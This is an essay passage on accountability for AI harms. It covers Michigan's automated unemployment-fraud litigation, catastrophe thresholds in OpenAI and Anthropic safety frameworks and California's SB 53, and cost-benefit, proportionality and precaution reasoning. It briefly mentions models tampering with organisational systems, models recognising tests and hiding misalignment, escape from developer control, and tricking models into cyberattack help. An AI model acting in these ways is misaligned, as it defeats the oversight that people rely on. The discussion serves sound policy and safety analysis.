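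The agency refunded about $20.8 million. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for the claimants, called the refund a drop in the bucket (Michigan Public, *State refund for unemployment insurance debacle “a drop in the bucket”*, 2017), and the lawsuit went on. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can sue the state for money when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such claims. The third would have kept an older test and refused damages in this case.

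A judge approved a $20 million settlement in January 2024. It covered only people whose first loss came on or after 9 March 2015, because claims against the state had a six-month deadline. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), 3,206 of the 8,205 people who qualified filed claims. After lawyers' fees and other costs, $13.2 million remained, or about $4,100 for each claimant. Lord said every claimant would receive more than the state had seized from them.

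### What individual challenges achieve

The main advantage of this method is that it collects information from the people who have it. Claimants knew which weeks they had worked, and the agency acknowledged that appeals often bring out facts it had not seen. An appeal can also expose a fault that nobody predicted, whereas a test before launch finds only what the testers think to look for.

Individual challenges also give ordinary people some power over an institution. A laid-off worker forced Michigan to defend its system in court for more than eight years and established a right to damages that now also protects other residents. A separate federal settlement, Bridge Michigan reported, required the agency to review the computer's cases, notify people and give them a chance to respond.

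But the appeals did not fix the system by themselves. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015, a month before Bauserman sued, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, requested the state's review, according to the Associated Press report. That review reversed about nine times as many findings as the appeals had considered. Defenders of individual rights can fairly reply that somebody had to complain first. According to Carr, claimants' challenges led lawyers to discover that the state had no evidence for its accusations.

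Appeals also correct only the errors that hurt the people affected, who have little reason to appeal a mistake in their favor. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a December 2023 audit found more than $245 million in potentially improper payments by the same agency to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

### Where the method fails, and how its defenders reply

Few people use their rights. In Michigan, appeals settled only about 7% of the fraud cases. Bad notice is surely a large part of the reason, since many people learned of the finding after the deadline had passed. But about 60% of those eligible for the settlement did not claim their share either, although their lawyers had identified them and the money was available. Better letters would help, but when a right depends on people coming forward, many probably never will. Automatic review of every case, which Michigan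 eventually carried out, works better, and it is much more like regulation than an appeal.

A different problem arises when many people each lose a small amount. If a faulty program costs 100,000 people $20 each, the total is $2 million, but it isn't worth hiring a lawyer to recover $20. The standard answer is a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Class actions worked in Michigan's state courts, but in the federal case the trial judge refused to certify a class, which left four claimants by the time of the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The appeals court found that these four had received notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money. It ruled that two supervisors were immune from the claims because no clearly established law forbade what they had done. It did not decide whether the notices satisfied due process.

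Some harm involves no decision that anyone could appeal. A woman who never sees a job advertisement, because software shows it mostly to men, has received no refusal and may never know that the job existed. The *SCHUFA* ruling helps a little, because it lets people challenge a score that comes before the final decision, but they still need to know that the score exists.

Critics also doubt that human review improves decisions. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* argues that adding human review even to a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. Michigan's figures don't settle the question. Cases handled by an investigator were reversed much less often, but they may have been stronger to begin with, and their 44% reversal rate was still very high. One alternative is a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which would let people challenge a program's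 error rates but not entitle them to a human judge.

Defenders disagree about how to answer. If hearings exist to reduce errors, as the *Mathews* test mostly assumes, then a hearing that adds errors is hard to justify. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because a utilitarian calculation projects that they would be better off. On that view, the woman is owed an answer even if the program is very accurate. The argument is strongest when the state accuses someone of fraud, and weaker when the extra hearings use up money that would have paid for other people's care.

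The most serious limit is that no remedy can undo some harms. Michigan's settlement included hardship awards for events such as evictions and bankruptcies, and 969 people received an average of $4,131, but these awards could not restore a lost home. The law can address this problem by requiring a hearing before the harm occurs. *Goldberg* required one before welfare payments stopped because a family needs money to live on while it waits for a decision. But an agency can hold a hearing in advance only because it knows whose payments it is about to stop, and nobody knows before an attack who the victims will be.

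## How safety researchers turn catastrophe estimates into rules

Nobody can give notice and a hearing to the unknown victims of a future attack, so safety researchers begin with the attack and work backwards to a rule. The reasoning has six steps:

1. describe a way in which AI could cause a disaster;
2. estimate how likely the disaster is and how much damage it would do;
3. work out what a model would have to be able to do for it to happen;
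4. test models for that capability;
5. set a threshold, the level at which the capability becomes too dangerous to leave alone;
6. decide which safeguards a developer needs at that level, and whether it must stop without them.

### From a scenario to a safeguard

An AI model might help a small group carry out a biological attack. In one possible scenario, which researchers call a threat model, a few people with science degrees use the AI model to obtain and release a known pathogen.

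The next step is to estimate expected harm, which is probability times loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an attack would kill a million people, and that its yearly chance is 1 in 10,000 without AI help and 3 in 10,000 with this model on the market. The model then adds 200 expected deaths a year, raising the total from 100 to 300.

The developer can get a much smaller figure by choosing a different baseline. If rival models have already raised the chance to 2.9 in 10,000, one more model adds only 10 expected deaths. This is its marginal risk, the amount it adds to the risk other systems would pose anyway. The calculation is correct, but if every company makes it, nobody is held responsible for the other 190 expected deaths. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, marginal risk can help to justify going ahead.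 If it plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the risk assessment.

Nobody can directly measure a catastrophe risk of 1 or 3 in 10,000, but a developer can measure whether its model gives novices useful help with the hard parts of the attack, so the rule depends on that capability. If the model exceeds the capability threshold, the developer might have to filter out dangerous requests and protect the model from theft. The weak point is the list of scenarios, because developers won't test for dangers that no one has described.

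### Where the probabilities come from

Researchers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. One substitute is expert elicitation, in which they ask specialists for a probability and combine the answers, often by taking the median. Another is to ask forecasters whose earlier predictions have proved accurate. Researchers also test models' capabilities, because a scenario is less likely if the model fails at a necessary step. Accidents provide further evidence. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic cited cybersecurity incidents involving its models when it raised the risk level from "very low" to "low" for a category that includes AI models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

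Estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38%, and months of discussion did little to close the gap. Both groups answered before ChatGPT was released, so the figures are better evidence of how far informed people can disagree than of the risk today. The gap still matters because expected harm rises in proportion to probability, so the specialists' estimate implies about eight times as much expected harm as the forecasters'.

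In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp call this kind of calculation false precision. They argue that expected-value reasoning works best with observed frequencies, such as those of coin flips, whereas surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgments about something unprecedented. They also object to multiplying a 1% chance of catastrophe by a nearly infinite number of future people, because the result outweighs any concern for people alive now. They suspect that forecasters neglect slower routes to disaster, such as rights violations that weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against large threats.

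The point about future people has little bearing on the rules discussed here. The million victims in the example would all be people living at the time, and California's definition of catastrophe starts at 51 victims. The charge of false precision is harder to answer. Defenders can say that a company releasing a model has already treated the risk as acceptable, and a written estimate at least lets others see and challenge that assumption. Thresholds also avoid part of the dispute. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.4% and someone who puts it at 3% can still agree on whether a model can break into a well-defended computer, though they will probably disagree about where to set the threshold and how much to spend on safeguards.

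### Two company frameworks in 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026, has two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open unprecedented routes, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that High models need safeguards before release and Critical models also need them during development. The table compares one threshold from OpenAI's framework with one from Anthropic's.

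| Step | OpenAI: cyberattacks, Critical level | Anthropic: known biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Criminals use the model to attack well-protected systems, or the model does so unprompted | People with basic technical training use the model to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it |
| Threshold | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | The model gives such people significant help with a weapon that could do catastrophic damage |
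| Evidence | Benchmarks and expert assessment | Evaluations and other evidence, with no fixed test set in advance |
| Response | Safeguards during development and before release | Filters, access controls, security measures and continual attempts to defeat them |
| Final decision | Management, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff |

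OpenAI's threshold affected what the company did in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that lacked stricter security controls. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, on the latest models meant for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

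OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI released the model two days later with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger.

The threshold was not the only cause, because OpenAI linked the training pause to the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. The word "sufficiently" also leaves a lot to judgment. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Other safeguards should catch some of the remaining 8.5%, but OpenAI did not say in the announcement what failure rate would have kept Astra off the market.

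Anthropic has weakened its rule on when to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, reasoning that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other developers don't. It still promises to delay a highly capable model when there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

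This may be a realistic view of competition, but it makes a company's safety standard depend partly on its opinion of its rivals. The policy also lets Anthropic pause whenever it chooses. On 30 November 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported a six-week delay to the next model.

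Some thresholds are written precisely. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research applies if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the speed of AI progress. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

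A precise threshold can still be hard to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than the company would like.

### Safety cases

When tests can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer has to argue that the model is safe even if it has that capability. This argument is called a safety case, and it uses structured reasoning and evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic now bases its industry recommendations on "strong" arguments of this kind instead of fixed safety levels.

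Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is much like a safety case. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic divides its argument here into eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that its list of scenarios is sufficient. Critics can therefore challenge a specific claim instead of a general assurance.

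Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice is "very unlikely". It bases this on four lines of evidence, from earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process and tests of behaviour. Each line alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each line has a 1 in 5 chance of missing a misaligned model. If the lines are independent, all four miss it only once in 625 cases. If they share a weakness, the chance that all four miss it could be close to 1 in 5. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

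### Why statutes define catastrophe by numbers

GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for frontier AI laws in California, New York and the EU. But a legislature can't simply copy the frameworks' wording. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and a company could argue for years about whether a particular danger would destabilise a global system. A court can more easily apply a numerical threshold for deaths or damage. Such a threshold also limits a law to extreme events, which makes it easier to pass.

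The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that one of a developer's frontier models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth over $1 billion. A California Assembly committee's analysis of the bill adds that the harm must arise from a single incident of a listed kind. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), these include help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes committed without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition excludes risks from publicly accessible information and from lawful federal activity. It determines which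 dangers developers must address in their required safety documents.

The statute sets a numerical threshold for the loss but not for its probability, so lawyers could dispute whether even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths is "material". Because the statute counts each incident separately, a model could also contribute to 40 deaths in each of 20 incidents, 800 in total, without reaching the threshold.

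An earlier California Assembly analysis shows that the bill once required more than 100 victims, and no calculation produced the later figure of 50. New York's legislature also started from 100 deaths or $1 billion in its RAISE Act. *Testimony* (2026), submitted to a state senate hearing that January, attributes those figures to the state's legislation. New York has since amended the act to bring it closer to California's.

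### Who falls below the threshold

The critics who submitted that testimony agreed that governments must regulate catastrophic risks, but argued that a law limited to those risks excludes current harms to marginalised and working-class New Yorkers. They wanted the law to define "high risk" by how and on whom an organisation uses a system, not by the computing power used to build it. The home-care agency's algorithm would then count as high-risk even if it were cheap and simple.

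The usual reply is that different laws can deal with different harms. Just Security's *Weighing the Risks* argues that the problems are not mutually exclusive and that different groups have to work on them at the same time. Anthropic likewise deals with other harms outside its catastrophe policy. That reply is good where the other laws exist, but less convincing in a state like Colorado, which in 2026 dropped its duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

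Totals also don't show who is hurt. California's count treats any 51 victims alike, whether they are a random sample of the population or all patients at one poorly funded hospital. Supporters can fairly say that this gives everyone equal weight. It also protects people whom no existing group represents. But some people can still be more exposed than others, and a developer could report this alongside the total by estimating who would be most at risk in each scenario.

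### Who can contest the estimate

Someone refused home care can ask for the reasons and appeal, but people who might die in an attack have no such way to challenge a developer's estimate. The companies' own executives make the final decisions. Anthropic requires outside review of a risk report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the published version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewer can publish a disagreement but can't block a release. Roughly once a year, a separate outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

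Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the gap, but outsiders who read its earlier assurances had little chance of finding it themselves.

Developers have reason to keep some information secret, since details of a weapons test could help an attacker. But they increasingly accept that outsiders need more power. Anthropic's policy recommends that third parties eventually decide which safety arguments are adequate. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. These measures would let experts, but not the people at risk, contest an estimate. The *Dun & Bradstreet* rule on trade secrets suggests a way to handle the secrecy, by letting a regulator or court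 see the material.

### Kaminski's critique of risk regulation

Kaminski argues more generally in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that risk regulation usually assumes people will adopt a technology and then tries to repair it. Astra fits this description, since OpenAI released it less than four weeks after announcing that the model might have reached the highest danger level. The frameworks allow for a halt, which makes them stricter than many of the laws Kaminski had in mind, but the halts so far have been short.

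Kaminski also argues that risk regulation can make policy choices look like technical ones. Engineers can estimate how often a safeguard fails, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question, and the public has had little say in it. OpenAI's handling of persuasion fits Kaminski's complaint that regulators favour what is easy to measure. In 2025 the company took persuasion, the risk that its models could manipulate people's opinions, out of its *Preparedness Framework* and left it to other policies and usage restrictions.

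Even so, Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*, also by Kaminski, lists several good reasons to regulate risk. Lawsuits handle AI harms badly because AI often harms many people at once, causation is hard to prove, and some of the harm has not happened yet.

Kaminski's hardest objection to answer from within the method is that it gives victims no remedy. If somebody used Astra in an attack despite its safeguards, OpenAI's framework would give the victims no claim to compensation. A safety researcher can reply that people benefit more from preventing an attack than from being compensated for it, but this doesn't help those who are harmed when prevention fails. The method is compatible with a remedy, though, and Kaminski counts liability among the tools that lawmakers have neglected. A legislature could use the same threshold to require safeguards and to make the developer compensate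 victims if those safeguards fail.

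## Weighing an unlikely catastrophe by proportionality, precaution and cost-benefit analysis

Agreeing on a capability threshold does not settle how much society should give up to make a disaster less likely. Suppose a government is considering a rule that would delay frontier releases by six months for extra testing, which would cost companies and their customers $20 billion. The government fears an attack that would kill a million people, and it values each life at $10 million, so the loss would be $10 trillion.

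Officials and judges have three main rules for such a choice. Under cost-benefit analysis, the government values the delay's gains and losses in money and orders it if the gains are larger. Proportionality is a legal test of whether a measure that restricts someone's rights is suitable, necessary and not excessive for its aim. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone protection against serious harm.

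### The cost-benefit sum

The benefit of the delay is the reduction in the probability of the attack, multiplied by $10 trillion. The delay breaks even when that benefit equals $20 billion:

$20 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points.

If the delay lowers the chance from 1% to 0.7%, it is worth $30 billion and the government should go ahead with it. In the earlier example, the new model raised the yearly chance of a biological attack by 2 in 10,000. Removing all of that added risk for a full year would be worth only $2 billion, a tenth of what the delay costs.

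The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies routinely use about that figure or more. Poorer people can pay less, so the method puts a lower value on their lives, which makes it awkward to apply to a pathogen that could kill people anywhere in the world.

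Economists also discount future losses, counting a loss for less the later it comes. At 3% a year, a $10 trillion loss ten years from now counts as $7.4 trillion today, and the break-even reduction in the chance of an attack rises to 0.27 points. If the attack is fifty years away, the loss counts as $2.3 trillion, and the delay has to lower the chance by almost 0.9 points to break even.

Costs and risks have to be measured over the same period. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) argues that the annual cost of protection against tsunamis should be compared with the annual expected loss. So if the delay rule costs $20 billion a year, it has to lower the annual chance of an attack by 0.2 percentage points.

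The delay could also hold up medical discoveries. If those discoveries would have saved 1,000 people, the delay would cost another $10 billion and the break-even point would rise to 0.3 points. In earlier work, Jones found that people should accept fairly large risks from AI if the technology also reduces mortality. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones's model as showing that faster growth without longer lives justifies the risk only for people who continue to value extra income highly as they get richer.

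The government doesn't need an exact probability to use this calculation. *‘We simply do not know’*, by the law professor Cass Sunstein, recommends break-even analysis when experts can give only a range. If they agree that the delay would lower the chance of catastrophe by between 0.3 and 2 percentage points, the government should order it, because even a reduction of 0.3 points is enough to justify the delay. A range from 0.01 to 2 points would not settle the question, because the break-even point falls within it.

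### Why very large losses can swamp the sum

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, applied cost-benefit analysis to human extinction in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He put the cost at $600 trillion, according to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of the book. He counted six billion deaths, doubled that number to account for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. That figure is so low because he cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for the cut persuasive. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article on lawsuits against particle colliders, also rejects the cut, on the grounds that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it.

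Posner's treatment of colliders shows how sensitive a cost-benefit calculation can be to its inputs. When Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new collider in 2000, some people worried that it might create a particle that would turn the whole Earth into a dense ball about 100 metres wide. Posner valued the project at $400 million after costs, before counting this danger. A 1 in 10 million chance of the disaster each year for ten years subtracted $500 million, so the collider was not worth running. Parson then tried an upper bound of 1 in 500 million a year, calculated at CERN, the European physics laboratory. This subtracted only $10 million, which made the collider clearly worth running. Using a normal value of life would have moved the result back toward rejecting the collider.

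Posner also worked backwards, dividing what a society spends on avoiding a disaster by the loss it would suffer, to find the probability that its spending implies. A government that refuses the $20 billion delay is likewise acting as if the delay would lower the chance of an attack by less than 0.2 percentage points. Parson notes that the method is a variant of a judge's formula for negligence and warns that it is only a rough guide. If nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however terrible it is.

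The size of the loss poses a different problem, because the imagined attack kills exactly a million people but a real pathogen might kill far more. Suppose an attack that kills ten times as many people is only five times less likely, with a 1% chance of a million deaths, 0.2% of ten million and 0.04% of a hundred million. The expected deaths are then 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000, so the least likely attack adds the most to the expected toll. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when the probability of extreme events falls this slowly.

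Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, proved that ignorance can itself produce fat tails, which make extreme outcomes more likely. The ignorance arises because nobody can learn from a limited number of past events exactly how widely future outcomes will vary. Each further loss also does more harm when people have less left. In Weitzman's model, the harm from larger and larger disasters grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected value of having a little more to live on in the future becomes infinite. Taken literally, this result, known as the "dismal theorem", implies that society should give up nearly everything it has to be safer.

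Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The LawAI paper *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) notes that the loss can't be infinite because extinction is the worst that can happen. Weitzman had anticipated this and set a minimum level of consumption below which people die. With a conventional value of life, the minimum was 1% of today's consumption, and with a value ten times higher it was 0.1%. This makes the expected loss finite, but its size still depends heavily on the minimum, which nobody knows how to set.

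Jones calculated large but finite amounts to spend on reducing AI risk, without counting future generations. Someone whose life is worth $10 million should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. That is more than annual US output per person, about $85,000, but it protects perhaps forty years of life. Jones then adjusted for how well the spending works. The main case assumes that there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, that at most half of this risk can be removed, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

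Jones also ran 10 million simulations with other assumptions. The optimal amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was too small or the spending did too little. It is also zero if the starting risk is 0.1% and the other main assumptions are unchanged. The effectiveness of the spending is an assumption in this model, and there is little evidence for measuring it in the case of AI. A government considering the delay has the same difficulty, because it needs to know what six more months of testing would achieve as well as how likely an attack is.

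Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that society should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid extinction by AI. The result holds even with the low estimates of the risk from Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for doubting the danger. But their figure is the value of complete safety, which no real policy can provide.

### Proportionality

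Courts in the European Union and many other places apply proportionality when a government restricts a right. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business, which a developer could invoke against the delay. It also protects scientific research and the freedom to receive information, so a hospital researcher waiting for the model might have a stronger claim than the company. The people the attack would kill have a right to life. Under the Charter, a government may limit rights only when necessary to serve a genuine public interest or protect the rights of others. The government must therefore justify the delay, and the developer does not have to prove that the model is safe.

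A judge would begin with suitability, meaning whether the delay would help prevent the attack. Governments usually pass this step because a partial contribution is enough. The delay could still fail it if attackers can already download an equally capable model, or if nobody uses the six months for testing.

The delay is necessary only if no less restrictive measure would work as well. The developer might offer to release the model on time with filters that block dangerous questions about biology. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of an attack by 0.30 points, while the filters lower it by 0.27 points and cost $2 billion. Strictly speaking, the delay passes this step, because the filters do not protect people quite as well.

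The delay would probably fail at the balancing step, where the judge weighs the seriousness of the restriction against the importance of what it achieves. The delay costs $18 billion more than the filters and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only another 0.03 points, which a cost-benefit analyst would value at $3 billion. The judge can reach the same result without assigning dollar values. But a judge may also distinguish between a six-month wait for a better shopping assistant and the same wait for a tool that a patient's treatment depends on, even if customers would pay the same for both.

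Proportionality leaves some room to act on incomplete evidence. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on using an antibiotic in animal feed. Officials feared that this use would make human infections harder to treat. The court held that the EU could act before scientists were certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The government would probably need more than one expert's guess about an attack to justify the delay. Its case would be much stronger if tests showed that the model helps novices with the hard steps.

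### Precaution

The precautionary principle comes in weak and strong versions. Under the standard weak version, the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The requirement that measures be cost-effective keeps this version close to cost-benefit analysis. The strong version comes from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists at Wingspread in Wisconsin, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*. The Wingspread statement puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity, so an AI developer would have to show that its model is safe.

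In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) objected that strong precaution forbids every option, including doing nothing, because all of them carry risks. Releasing the models might enable the attack, but delaying them might hold back a vaccine. If a lack of proof is enough to forbid releasing them, it is also enough to forbid delaying them. He argued that the principle seems to give an answer only because people ignore some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, fear dangers that come easily to mind and neglect how likely those dangers are.

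Supporters reasonably reply that a legislature can decide where the burden of proof falls. For example, a drug company has to prove that its medicine is safe, but nobody has to prove that waiting for the medicine is safe. This makes the rule usable, but waiting may still cause deaths, and someone has to decide that those deaths are worth accepting.

Sunstein later defended a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), arguing that governments should take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. People sometimes fail to grasp how much a catastrophic loss should count, and politicians may put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) adds that governments should pay to keep their options open when a harm may be irreversible and they know little about it. On this view, the $20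 billion pays for time to learn about the harm. That time is most valuable for a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall it once it is released.

In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein considers when a government should follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher John Rawls thought this reasonable when nobody has reliable probabilities, the chooser cares little about the gains given up and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gives the example of a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, most people would choose the second. Gardiner adds that the danger must be credible for maximin to apply.

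Sunstein replies that governments rarely get such an easy choice, since removing the worst risks of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health and wealth. A regulator should therefore consider how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much the precaution costs. The six-month delay does well on both counts because it costs only 0.2% of the loss it might prevent, but a permanent ban would be much harder to defend.

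The costs of repeated precautions also add up. If a government spent $20 billion guarding against each of 1,000 possible catastrophes, the total would be $20 trillion, and it might have nothing left for dangers that are less severe but far more likely. The American Economic Association describes work by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showing that cost-benefit analysis can also break down when analysts assess catastrophes one at a time.

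### Where the rules agree and where they part

The table applies the rules to four versions of the delay.

| What the government knows | Cost-benefit analysis | Proportionality | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay lowers the chance by 1 point, and nothing cheaper works | Delay, for a benefit of $100 billion | Delay, if the evidence is sound | Delay |
| The delay lowers the chance by 0.02 points | Release, since the benefit is only $2 billion | Probably release | Weak version: release. Strong version: delay |
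| Filters protect almost as well for $2 billion | Release with filters | Release with filters | Weak version: release with filters. Strong version: delay until the developer proves that they work |
| The danger is credible, but nobody can estimate its probability | No clear answer | Depends on the evidence of danger | Strong version: delay. Sunstein's narrower rule: probably delay |

When the probability of a catastrophe is unknown, the outcome depends largely on who has to produce the evidence. If neither side can produce any, the developer wins under proportionality and the government wins under strong precaution. A lawyer who defends developers' rights and a safety researcher who wants proof of safety may agree on how little anyone knows and still want opposite results.

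Sunstein and Phillips-Robins disagree about whether an unknown probability is a problem. Phillips-Robins argues that policymakers always act on some implicit probability, because doing nothing is also a choice. Anyone who crosses a road has in effect judged that the risk is small. Maximin is also little help in practice, because no policy rules out the worst case. If the rule applies only to credible dangers, policymakers need a probability to decide which dangers are credible.

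Sunstein accepts that choices reveal implicit probabilities, but denies that this makes the probabilities reliable. Sunstein's two Labradors also make choices about cars and strangers that imply probabilities, and nobody would base a policy on those. Sunstein seems right that ministers don't turn a guess into knowledge by acting on it. But Sunstein also thinks complete ignorance is rare, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. Phillips-Robins doesn't trust the numbers alone either, and wants agencies to give a convincing argument in words for any calculation that relies on a tiny chance of an enormous loss.

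### Which rules AI proposals use

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide for companies that make general-purpose AI (GPAI), includes a "Principle of Proportionality to Systemic Risks", which mostly means that companies should examine larger risks more thoroughly. This is much looser than the test a judge would apply to a restriction of rights. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that the available data are too poor to assess fully. A developer sets criteria for acceptable risk, checks its model against them and decides whether to go ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called this part of the code the clearest account so far of how the EU expects companies to test and secure frontier AI.

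The Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence comes much closer to strong precaution. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that the technology was safe and public support for building it. In *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate on The Cognitive Revolution, the institute's president Max Tegmark defended this position against the policy analyst Dean Ball, who emphasised experimentation and competition. The demand for public support goes beyond precaution, because it would let the public refuse a technology that experts had declared safe.

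Company frameworks are also quite precautionary. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out the Critical level, which in effect put the burden of proof on the developer. California's SB 53 requires developers to address "material" risks of catastrophe, but neither the statute nor the EU code requires anyone to assign a monetary value to lives. Among the work discussed here, full cost-benefit calculations appear mainly in economics papers such as Jones's.

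Some lawyers defend weighing, and safety researchers do not always maximise expected value, contrary to a common belief. Posner was a judge, Sunstein is a law professor and Phillips-Robins wrote for a legal institute, and all three defend some form of cost-benefit reasoning. American judges weigh error rates against costs when they decide how much procedure a person is due, and the last step of proportionality is a kind of weighing. Safety researchers often prefer fixed thresholds, under which a company stops at a certain level of danger without first calculating whether stopping is worth the cost.

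There is good reason to be wary of relying on expected value alone. If extinction is bad enough, a tiny and doubtful chance of preventing it outweighs a programme that will almost certainly save thousands of people from air pollution. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. Phillips-Robins suggests treating claims of enormous benefits with extra suspicion, because a claim that a policy will save billions of lives is more likely to be mistaken than a claim that it will save ten.

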